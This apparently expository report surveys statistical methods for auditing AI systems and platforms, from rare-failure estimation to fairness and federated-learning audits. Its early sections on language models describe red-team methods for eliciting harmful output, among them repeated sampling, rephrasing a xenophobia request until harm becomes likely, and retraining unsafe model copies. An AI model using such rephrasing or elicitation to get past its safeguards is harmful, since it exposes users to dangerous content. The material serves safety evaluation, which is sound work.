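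When failures can take many forms, an auditor may also want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. The classical Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests reveal twelve kinds of failure, five of them once each, the estimate is 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this probability that remains valid even if the auditor checks it repeatedly. Testing can stop when the bound falls below an agreed limit.

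Plain testing requires too many trials to detect the rarest harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed testing budget, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety. It recommends that regulators ask for other kinds of evidence in these cases, rather than larger tests.

### Targeted search in language models

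A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

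Importance sampling reduces the number of answers an auditor needs to estimate how often a model gives harmful ones. The auditor alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. In experiments, this method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

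An estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk from another. When Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase a request about spreading xenophobia in 25 ways, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst version. The researchers could check their estimates against only 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm the smallest ones. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to decide which answers are harmful.

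Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 10^11 answers to estimate a probability that small to within roughly 10%. They instead retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while penalising changes that strayed too far from the original. For events between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

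The tests mostly used harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular word fragment, in two small models so that the estimates could be compared with correct values. The error was considerable. For the rarest events in the smaller model, 95% of estimates based on 128 answers fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. If the retrained copy never finds one of the ways the event can happen, the estimates may look stable but be far too low.

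*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event without creating an unsafe model. The researchers generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the event and drop some of the others. If four copies replace an answer that represents 1% of the probability, each represents 0.25%, so the estimate is correct on average whichever answers they copy. It is precise only if the model's activations show early on which answers are likely to lead to the event, and an auditor with black-box access cannot see those activations.

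Searching for inputs that trigger a failure has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that such searches often find no trigger for the rarest outputs, which leads to an estimated probability of zero. An auditor should treat that zero as a failed search. A successful search proves a failure is possible but does not show how often users will encounter it.

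### Forecasting from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the test requests that come closest to causing a failure to predict the highest probability of failure among many more requests. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model will respond harmfully and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend the line to the larger number.

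For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. On the line, each tenfold increase in requests cuts the exponent of the probability by a third, so 10^−6 becomes 10^−4 and then about 10^−2.7. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

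Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on its Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. About a third of them were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

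The forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in requests. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, 2.5 million times as many as a test with 1,000 requests. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over so large an increase. Because the line depends on only ten scores, a few unusual requests can change its slope. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test. But attackers change their wording when an attempt fails, and Angell's results suggest how much such changes can matter.

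### Why explanations are hard to check

Firms sometimes explain individual decisions, and the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some of them. A lender might tell an applicant that it refuses people who have missed a payment and recently moved house. An auditor could test this by looking for other applicants who had done both and checking whether the lender refused them too.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines when such checks can succeed. In its framework, a local explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions within that region. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and estimates how often the explanations are wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where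 λ is the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region.

In high dimension, λ can be tiny. Suppose an explanation applies only to people who gave the same answers as the applicant to 20 of the lender's 200 questions, and each answer is an independent coin toss. The explanation then covers one person in 2^20, so λ is about one in a million. The lender has about a million applicants a year across all 20 countries, so the auditor can expect to find roughly one a year whom the explanation covers, but would need dozens to measure how often it is wrong.

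A firm cannot always solve this problem by giving broader explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed a dataset of three nested spheres, with d inputs. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation based on a weighted sum either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is about 10^−95 for 200 inputs. Real data may be easier to explain, and they consider some explanations of tables with few columns auditable. Their results do not cover Shapley values, a popular method that divides a score among the inputs, because it does not define a region.

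The auditor in this framework cannot choose the queries. An auditor who could choose them could invent applicants inside the region, but would still have to make them realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify the explanations in such settings, and that verification requires an auditor with more access to the model. An explanation can mislead even if it matches every decision in its region. For example, the rule about missed payments and house moves could be accurate while most of the people it excludes belong to one ethnic group.

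## Testing a system that differs by place and by user

A model that works well in one country or hospital may work badly in another, and a personalised platform may show two people in the same room entirely different posts. An auditor can test only some of the places or kinds of user, and has to work out how far the results apply to the rest.

### One model at many sites

Suppose many hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and an auditor measures its accuracy at some of them. Statisticians commonly divide each hospital's result into three parts:

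result at a site = overall mean + site effect + sampling error

The site effect is the lasting difference between one hospital and the average across hospitals. It can arise, for instance, because the hospital's patients are older or its laboratory uses different equipment. Sampling error arises because the auditor tests only some of the patients.

If the mean accuracy is 0.80 and the site effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95% of hospitals have an accuracy within 1.96 × 0.05 of the mean. A new hospital's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. Testing more patients at the same hospitals does not narrow this range, because it reflects real differences between hospitals.

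Testing more patients at each hospital reduces the sampling error but not the real variation between hospitals. With 400 patients per hospital, the sampling error has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. If the real variation has a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured results would have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.02²), or about 0.054, because variances add. In practice, the auditor observes only the 0.054, so they square it, subtract the sampling variance and take the square root to find the 0.05.

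An auditor with 8,000 test cases should therefore spread them across many hospitals. The standard error of the overall mean is 2.5 percentage points with 2,000 cases from each of four hospitals, but 1.2 points with 400 from each of 20. Testing few hospitals also makes it hard to estimate how much hospitals differ. If the auditor had tested 400 patients at each of only five hospitals, a standard formula that allows for this would widen the range for a new hospital to between 0.62 and 0.98.

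Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold hospitals across the United States a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in a single network and found that the model's performance varied among them. A regulator therefore can't rely on a developer's figures or on a test at one hospital.

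The invented lender operates in only 20 countries, so an auditor can test every branch. But a difference in approval rates between two branches may come from their models or from their applicants. The auditor can separate these causes by sending the same 5,000 applications to all 20 models. If one approves 60% of them and another 45%, the models differ. If all the models approve the same applications, any difference in the branches' approval rates comes from who applies in each country.

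### Joint tests in ten languages

A language model can behave differently in different languages even if its developer serves the same version everywhere. The international network of AI safety institutes examined this in a joint exercise led by Singapore, with participants from Japan, Kenya, France, the UK and elsewhere. The exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. It used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards.

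The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI model that judged the answers, which the participants compared with human reviewers. An unreliable judge can hide a real difference between languages or create a false one. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge recognises 90% of them in English but 60% in Telugu. The measured rates will be 9% and 6%, so the model will look safer in Telugu. Auditors need some human labels in every language to correct for this.

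### How an audit with simulated accounts works

Because a personalised feed depends on each user's history, auditors can create simulated accounts, also called sock puppets, whose history they control. Four studies published in 2026 used them on X, TikTok and YouTube. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Build profiles.** The auditor decides what kind of user each account represents and which attribute will differ between accounts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, described 14 imaginary Americans, or personas, using census data and a survey of political attitudes. They created 80 accounts for each.
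2. **Fix location and language.** Platforms can infer a user's location from the internet address. Auditors can route traffic through a server in the right country or, like Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, put their computers there. Escher's team worked in Kyrgyzstan and set the browsers to Kyrgyz.
3. **Interact.** Each account needs a history and a fixed rule for what to do next. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, had each account begin by searching for its assigned topics and watching 25 or 50 matching videos. After a day's wait, the accounts spent about an hour a day on the recommended feed. GPT-4.1 read each video's description and a transcript of its sound, and decided whether the account should watch, like and bookmark it or skip it.
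4. **Record.** The auditor saves everything the platform shows, including what the account skips.
5. **Label.** People or software sort the posts by topic, language or whatever else the audit concerns. If software does it, people check a sample.
6. **Compare with controls.** A control account matches the first in everything except the attribute under test, and runs at the same time. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21 that had the same sex, location and interest.

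Even accounts set up identically may see different posts, because recommendation systems test different posts on users and small differences in history build up. Auditors therefore need several accounts for each combination of attributes to learn how much the results vary by chance. Morosini's team had 20 accounts per combination, while Solarova's had one.

This method can establish causes. If the auditor assigns birth dates at random and the accounts otherwise behave alike, a consistent difference between age groups is caused by the stated age. But the method does not show how many real users have the same experience, because the accounts are usually new and have narrow interests, and the platform may recognise them as automated. They also add likes to real people's posts, which is a reason to use no more of them than necessary.

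### How data donation works

In data donation, real users give auditors records of what a platform showed them. The steps are similar, but the auditor observes behaviour instead of controlling it:

1. Recruit users from a defined population and ask for details such as age and region.
2. Obtain their consent and collect the records. Users can download their own data from the platform or install a browser extension that saves the feed as they see it.
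3. Delete other people's names and private messages, if possible before the records leave the user's device.
4. Label the posts and check a sample by hand.
5. Give more weight to donors from underrepresented groups, then compare the groups.

Data donation captures what people with years of history on a platform actually saw, but the records are incomplete. A download may list the videos a user watched but not those the platform offered, and a browser extension misses what happens in a phone app. Volunteers may also differ from other users in ways that weighting can't correct. Weighting also can't make up for a small sample. If only 50 of 1,000 donors are minors, the margin of error for a percentage among minors is about 14 points.

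Causes are harder to establish from donated data. If older donors see more advertisements for medicines, the platform may be responding to their age or to their searches. Morosini and colleagues note that platforms can test this by randomly assigning feeds to real users, but such experiments are rare and need the platform's cooperation. Privacy concerns can also rule out donation. Escher and colleagues chose simulated accounts to avoid large-scale surveillance of children. Where both methods are possible, an auditor could use donated data to find a pattern and simulated accounts to test what causes it.

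### AI agents as users of X

Most earlier simulated accounts followed simple scripts. Morosini's team instead had GPT-4o read each post and, acting as the account's persona, decide whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each was scheduled for eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on X's algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed, which is in reverse chronological order. Together they recorded more than 200,000 post views.

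The researchers measured amplification, the percentage by which a type of content's share of the "For You" feed exceeds its share of the "Following" feed. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of "Following" and were amplified by 39% (95% interval 14% to 70%), so they made up about 5.4% of "For You". Right-leaning posts were amplified by 23%, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change.

These averages combine very different results for different users. Amplification of toxic posts was 80% for accounts with left-leaning personas and not significant for those with right-leaning personas. The figures describe the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone, because "For You" also includes posts by people the user does not follow.

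To test whether X responds to a user's profile, the researchers ran 80 accounts for each persona, all with the same instructions for GPT-4o. Twenty kept the original profile, 20 had a different birth date, 20 had a display name suggesting another gender, and 20 had an internet address in a different location. Averaged over the personas, none of the 18 effects was significant after correction for multiple tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects passed the 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about 13. For each of the six types of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. X therefore seems to have responded to profiles in different directions for different users, but there is too little data to identify those users reliably.

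This resembles the problem with hospitals. The 1,120 accounts represent only 14 user personas, and adding more accounts per persona would provide no information about a fifteenth. The researchers therefore based the intervals for the amplification figures on the variation between personas.

GPT-4o may also imitate human users poorly. Morosini's team argue that its biases cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This holds if a bias shifts the results of all those accounts equally, which is uncertain because each choice GPT-4o makes can influence what X shows next.

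### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Its definition of an advertisement covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote, so it excludes a video for which a cosmetics company pays the influencer. Solarova and colleagues tested both kinds of advertising in December 2025, using German internet addresses and three pairs of accounts focused on beauty, fitness or gaming. Over ten days, the accounts received 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as commercial. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model about the type of advertising in about 90% of them. The team had dropped a fourth topic, politics, because both the model and the human annotators had trouble with it.

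The profiling effect is the share of an account's advertisements that match its interest, minus the share on the same topic among accounts in the same age group with other interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 creator promotions (91.9%) were about beauty. For the other two minors, 5 of 89 (5.6%) were, so the profiling effect was 86.3 percentage points.

| Account | Formal advertisements seen | Profiling effect, formal advertisements | Profiling effect, creator promotions |
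|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, beauty | 21 | −23.8 points | 86.3 points |
| Minor, fitness | 0 | Not measurable | 83.7 points |
| Minor, gaming | 7 | 33.3 points | 93.2 points |
| Adult, beauty | 6 | 16.4 points | 60.5 points |
| Adult, fitness | 301 | 10.4 points | 67.2 points |
| Adult, gaming | 208 | 14.4 points | 87.3 points |

Solarova's team conclude that TikTok complied with the ban for formal advertisements, but they base this on only 28 advertisements shown to minors. The profiling effect for the gaming account was statistically significant by the researchers' own test, although Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The evidence is compatible with compliance but can't rule out profiling.

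The result for creator promotions is much clearer. The minors saw 237 of them, 223 without a label from the platform's disclosure tool, and over 90% matched the account's interest. TikTok recommends these promotions in the same way as other videos, so an account that receives mostly beauty videos will also receive beauty promotions. The high match rate therefore does not mean that anyone singled out minors for advertising. To find out whether promotions were more closely targeted than other videos, an auditor would have to compare them with the non-commercial videos in the same feed.

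### Topic drift on TikTok

A feed can also change as a user keeps watching. Pecher and colleagues followed 68 accounts with American internet addresses, most for 15 days in September 2025 and four for nine days in January 2026. The topics of interest were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the claim that the earth is flat, each with a stance for or against. Cooking was the neutral comparison.

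The first 32 accounts began with 25 videos on cooking and 25 on one of the disputed topics. Cooking soon dominated their feeds, and another 25 videos on the disputed topic after three days made little difference. Another 32 accounts, eight for each topic, began with a disputed topic only, but still watched, liked and bookmarked any cooking video that TikTok recommended. Over 15 days, the politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for the flat earth, 126 for vaccination and six for climate change.

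The share of cooking videos rose partly because of the study's design, since the accounts engaged with every cooking video they were shown. But the politics accounts followed the same rule, and politics still made up roughly 60% to 80% of their feeds. Differences in the number of available videos may explain some of the contrast, but the researchers doubt that they explain all of it, because hashtags about vaccines were also very popular.

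The last four accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics. On a scale from +1 for only right-wing videos to −1 for only left-leaning ones, their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. Earlier audits of TikTok around the 2024 election had found a tilt to the right. Both findings may be correct, because the news, the supply of videos and the algorithm can all change in a year. A test of four accounts over nine days cannot show which of these explains the difference.

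### YouTube recommendations recorded in Kyrgyzstan

Parents in Kyrgyzstan told researchers they feared that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Escher's team investigated this with simulated users in Bishkek, the capital, and in Kochkor, a village in a region where only 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers. They opened the YouTube homepage 232 times in each place as a new user. Kyrgyz and Russian videos appeared about equally often in Bishkek, and the results in Kochkor were not significantly different, so YouTube did not seem to adapt to the local language.

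The results differed when the researchers varied the user. They ran 59 searches typical of children and 85 typical of adults, in the original wording and in Kyrgyz and Russian translations. The odds of a Russian result were about 1.5 times as high for the children's searches as for the adults'. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Harry Potter", returned mostly Russian videos.

In a third experiment, each simulated user watched ten videos and then followed recommendations for eight steps. Those who started with Russian children's videos or Kyrgyz videos for adults continued to receive mostly videos in the same language. After Kyrgyz children's videos, the recommendations were mainly Kyrgyz at first, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words were both more common than Kyrgyz ones. This is good evidence that the Kyrgyz recommendations faded, but weaker evidence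 of a push towards Russian in particular. When a simulated child used a device on which an adult had watched Kyrgyz videos, Kyrgyz videos remained more common than Russian or English ones throughout.

Available software could not recognise spoken Kyrgyz, and titles were unreliable because YouTube had translated some automatically. Students in Bishkek therefore labelled all 10,741 videos by hand. Two people labelled each video, and a third decided if they disagreed. The search terms dated from May 2023. The simulated users were not signed in, so children with long YouTube histories may see something different.

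The team also tried the same audit in Algeria, expecting YouTube to promote French videos. It mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers could not interpret this without knowing what concerned people there. An auditor who copies a design from one country to another risks measuring the wrong thing.

### Choosing countries, languages, times and users

Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population, so a random sample of 10,000 EU users would include only about 12 people there. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) discusses stratified sampling, which can avoid this problem. The auditor divides posts or users into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and samples each separately. The strata can be countries, languages, periods or types of content.

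The auditor must then weight the results to get an overall figure. Suppose 1% of posts are illegal in a country with 90% of the users, and 6% in a country with the other 10%. If posts are distributed like users, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. An auditor who took equal samples from each country and forgot the weights would report 3.5%.

Assigning a post to a country or language can be difficult. Sekwenz's team give the example of a TikTok video with German text in the background, a French speaker, hashtags in English and French, and an English description. "Country" could mean where the author is, where the viewer is or whom the post addresses. The auditor should choose a definition before drawing the sample, because each definition produces a different sample.

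Timing matters most for risks that come and go. An audit of election misinformation has to cover the weeks before the vote in each country. It also has to collect posts quickly, since research cited by Sekwenz and colleagues found that about 2% of posts on Twitter became unavailable each month during the first year and a half. An auditor who waited six months would lose about 12%, probably including many of the worst posts. Even a prompt outside auditor sees only what remains after moderation, and needs a sample of uploads from the platform to find out what people tried to publish.

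Some users also face particular risks. Sekwenz's team mention LGBTQ users and female politicians before an election. These groups need their own strata in the sample, as do residents of small countries.

Sampling every combination of these divisions soon becomes impractical. Twenty-seven countries, four types of content and 12 months make 1,296 strata. Sampling 100 posts from each requires 129,600 posts, and the margin of error within a stratum can still be about ten percentage points. If two people label every post at the speed of the students in Bishkek, about two per minute, the work takes 2,160 hours. An auditor who mainly wants to compare countries could instead take 2,401 posts from each and spread them across months and content types in proportion to their numbers. That halves the work, to 64,827 posts, and gives each country a margin of about two points, but the auditor may miss a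 problem confined to one month or one type of video.

The EU's rules for platform audits require auditors to justify their sample sizes and methods, but Sekwenz's team found large differences in how much the first reports disclosed.

### Auditors who share their queries

Several auditors may test the same system at once. One agency might examine whether a lender treats men and women alike, while another compares age groups. Each application includes both sex and age, so each agency can reuse the other's queries.

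In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) simulated two auditors and found that sharing queries reduced the average error of the estimated parity gaps by 17.4% to 24.6%. Doubling a random sample would reduce the error by 29%. Sharing helped less because each auditor had split its own queries evenly between the two groups it was comparing, but the other auditor's queries were not balanced between those groups. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the paper's formula predicts a reduction of about 23%.

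Closer coordination can make the estimates worse. De Vos's team also considered auditors who agree beforehand to divide their queries equally among all combinations of attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 combinations, so if five auditors have 500 queries each, every combination receives about 78 of the 2,500, even one that contains 40% of all applicants. The error for that large group then strongly affects the result. On the largest dataset, the error rose when the fifth auditor joined, while estimates kept improving for auditors who chose their queries independently and shared the answers afterwards. The simulations used existing data in place of a working model's answers, so they did not test whether agencies could share records legally or on time.

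Auditors who hold medical records or job applications may be unable to share them, but they can exchange counts of favourable decisions for each group. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows why local results alone can mislead. Suppose one auditor has files on 900 women and 100 men from a region where a lender approves 80% of applicants of each sex. Another has files on 100 women and 900 men from a region where it approves 20% of each. Neither auditor finds a gap, but their combined counts show that the lender approves 74% of women and 26% of men. The combined figures are correct for these 2,000 people, but a regulator also needs the local results, which show that the gap comes from the difference between regions.

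An auditor working secretly for the company could send false counts. In one experiment with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of −0.23, two dishonest ones were enough to make the model appear fair. To prevent this, Biswas and colleagues divide the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries per auditor. Each auditor then gives less weight to others whose new counts do not fit their earlier ones. Honest auditors draw from the same files every time, so their counts stay fairly steady, but a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its counts to offset everyone else's.

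With this defence, no clearly or moderately unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the permitted limit were harder to judge, because a small shift could change the result. The method assumes that the participants know one another's identities, that the dishonest auditors do not coordinate, and that the company can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary ones.

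## Auditing models trained at several sites

The lender's 20 branches could train their base model together by federated learning, sharing changes to the model instead of loan files. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) points out that no participant in such training observes the whole process. The server combines the changes without seeing the training data, and the sites cannot see how it combines them.

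### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server sends the current model to every site. Site i trains a copy on its own n_i records and returns an update u_i, which is the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to sites with more data:

new model = old model + Σ (n_i / N) × u_i

N is the total number of records at the participating sites. Suppose three branches have 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 records, and their updates change one of the model's weights by +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04. The server adds 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.052 to that weight. If the smallest branch falsely claims 200,000 records, its share of the average rises from 20% to 71%.

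| Step | What an auditor can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The server sends the model | The model, the time and the list of recipients | Whether each site really starts from that model |
| Each site trains its copy | The agreed instructions, and the data if the auditor may visit the site | From outside the site, the data and the way the site trained |
| The sites send updates | Each update and the claimed number of records, if the server can read and keep them | The records behind the update |
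| The server averages the updates | The arithmetic, by repeating it with the saved updates | Any update that the server dropped without recording it |
| The server has a new model | Its weights and its answers to test queries | Which site's data caused a fault |

The auditor can repeat the averaging only if the server saves every update. For a small neural network with 202,001 parameters, 20 updates take up about 16 megabytes per round. A single update to a model with ten billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at the same precision.

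### Protecting updates and tracing bad ones

Saving updates creates a privacy problem, because an update can reveal information about the records used to compute it, and sometimes others can reconstruct the records from it. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. For example, two sites with updates of 5 and 3 can secretly agree on a random number, such as 40. One site adds it and sends 45, while the other subtracts it and sends −37. The server adds these to get the correct total of 8, but cannot recover either update.

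If the first site's update were 500, the total would look strange, but the server could not tell which site was responsible. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does not stop a site from sending a faulty or malicious update. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a protocol for hospitals' brain-wave recordings that adds signed evidence of which sites a round included. This evidence constrains the server but does not help an auditor find the site that sent the bad update.

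*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) proposes a compromise for groups whose members want to take part anonymously. Each member splits its update between two servers, neither of which can read it alone. Together, the servers check that the update is not too large. If a member sends an oversized update or submits twice in one round, a public log records a fault. One committee can then link that fault to earlier ones by the same unknown member. A second committee can help identify the member only after an agreed number of linked faults. In the prototype, creating a submission took about two milliseconds and checking it took three.

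The scheme relies on the two servers following the rules and not colluding. Updates within the size limit never count as faults, however harmful, and nobody can trace them later. If the lender's regulator discovered after a year that the model had become biased against older applicants, it probably could not tell from this log which branch was responsible.

How much protection an update needs also depends on who receives it. In *Federated Forensics*, Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a regional police hub may be entitled to see its own agencies' updates, while a foreign recipient may need stronger restrictions. They say the conflict between privacy and traceability is latent in healthcare and finance, because no outsider there disputes where one institution's contribution came from. That seems too optimistic, since a regulator investigating a discriminatory lending model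 would want to know where a contribution came from.

### Calculating an overall gap from counts

A regulator can calculate the trained model's parity gap without collecting any loan files. Each site reports four numbers: its approvals a_i and applicants A_i in group 1, and its approvals b_i and applicants B_i in group 0. The overall gap is:

G = Σa_i / ΣA_i − Σb_i / ΣB_i

This is exactly the gap the regulator would find by pooling the files. Averaging the sites' own gaps generally gives a different answer, because it ignores how many members of each group a site has. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors testing the same model with separate sets of test cases. The middle 90% of the local estimates spanned 0.14 when the sets were similar and 1.81 when they were very different.

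Even a correct total can mislead. Consider two sites with 120 applicants each:

| | Group 1 approved | Group 0 approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | −10 points |
| Site B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | −10 points |
| Both sites | 84 of 120 (70%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | +30 points |

Group 0 does better at both sites but much worse overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because most of group 1 applied at site A, which approves far more people, while most of group 0 applied at site B. To remove the effect of where people applied, the regulator can weight the sites the same way for both groups. With equal weights, the approval rates are 50% for group 1 and 60% for group 0, so the gap is −10 points again.

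*FedFACT* (2025) distinguishes global fairness, which concerns the gap across all sites, from local fairness, which concerns the gaps at individual sites. A regulator who looked only at the total might tell the lender to approve more applicants from group 0, which would widen the gap at both sites. But the total may also point to a real problem that does not show up in the local figures. If site B serves a district where most of group 0 lives, and the lender is stricter there without good reason, that strictness harms group 0. The regulator therefore has to find out why site B refuses so many people.

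The counts also have to be accurate. If site B reported 66 approvals for group 0 instead of 30, the audit would show no overall gap. A regulator can guard against false counts by checking a random sample of files at the site or comparing the counts with the loans the site paid out. Very small counts also create a privacy risk. If only one member of group 0 applied, the count reveals whether that person was approved.

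Sites can encrypt their figures so that others can add them up without reading them. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's use of this technique to measure how its ranking systems treat different racial and ethnic groups. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race or ethnicity, so one team estimates probabilities for the others, mainly from surnames and locations. Another team holds the ranking scores and outcomes. The teams combine their data in encrypted form and decrypt only the totals. This shows that the method works at scale, but both teams belong to the same company. A regulator and a lender would have less reason to trust each other's inputs, and encryption does not correct false inputs.

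### Proving that training followed agreed rules

Counts describe how the finished model behaves, so they cannot show whether each site trained it as agreed. George and colleagues developed PoCoFL to check this for groups such as hospitals training a diagnostic model. In the simplest version, the hospitals agree that each locally trained model must keep its error on the hospital's own data below a limit. Each hospital publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes its data without revealing them. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the model's error on the sealed data is below the limit and that the number of records matches the claimed n_i. The server then proves that it used every recorded update exactly once and with the right weight. An auditor can repeat these checks later from the saved messages, without seeing any patient's record.

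This version makes the updates public, which creates a privacy risk. Another version encrypts them but checks a simpler rule that limits the size of each update.

George and colleagues tested the rules on 100 simulated sites training a model to recognise handwritten digits. In two of the 100 rounds, a fifth of the sites replaced their model with one that always output "0". The final model's accuracy was 49.4% when the server rejected updates that broke the rule and 33.1% when it accepted every update. Both figures are poor, since ordinary models exceed 99% on this task, and each site used only six images per round. The researchers chose the error limit by trial and left out the cryptographic proofs, whose computational overhead they measured separately.

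With five sites, each site took between 80 and 640 seconds to produce a proof, depending on the rule, and a verifier took less than four seconds to check it. This suits a regulator, because the firm does most of the computation. But each site's proof in these three versions covered only two or four images. A lender's branch with 50,000 applicants a year would need a proof that covers far more data.

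A valid proof does not show that a site's records are real. The smallest branch could no longer claim 200,000 records after committing to 20,000, but it could invent 180,000 more and commit to those. The auditor also cannot tell from the proofs whether the server ignored an update before recording it. George and colleagues suggest registering each site's dataset when the site joins and keeping a public log of submissions. They intend such evidence to help with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

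### Recording who was allowed to take part

A site can follow every training rule and still have no right to participate, for instance because its ethics approval expired during the study. Hospitals have paid little attention to this. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 87 of 89 federated learning methods for healthcare did not verify the identity of the participating machines.

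FLA³'s developers installed the system at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Before each training round, it checks for each site that the study is still approved, that the site's membership is still valid, and that its role allows it to train the model. If any information is missing, the system refuses the request. It records the site, study, time and outcome of each decision, and can sign the record digitally so that any later change invalidates the signature.

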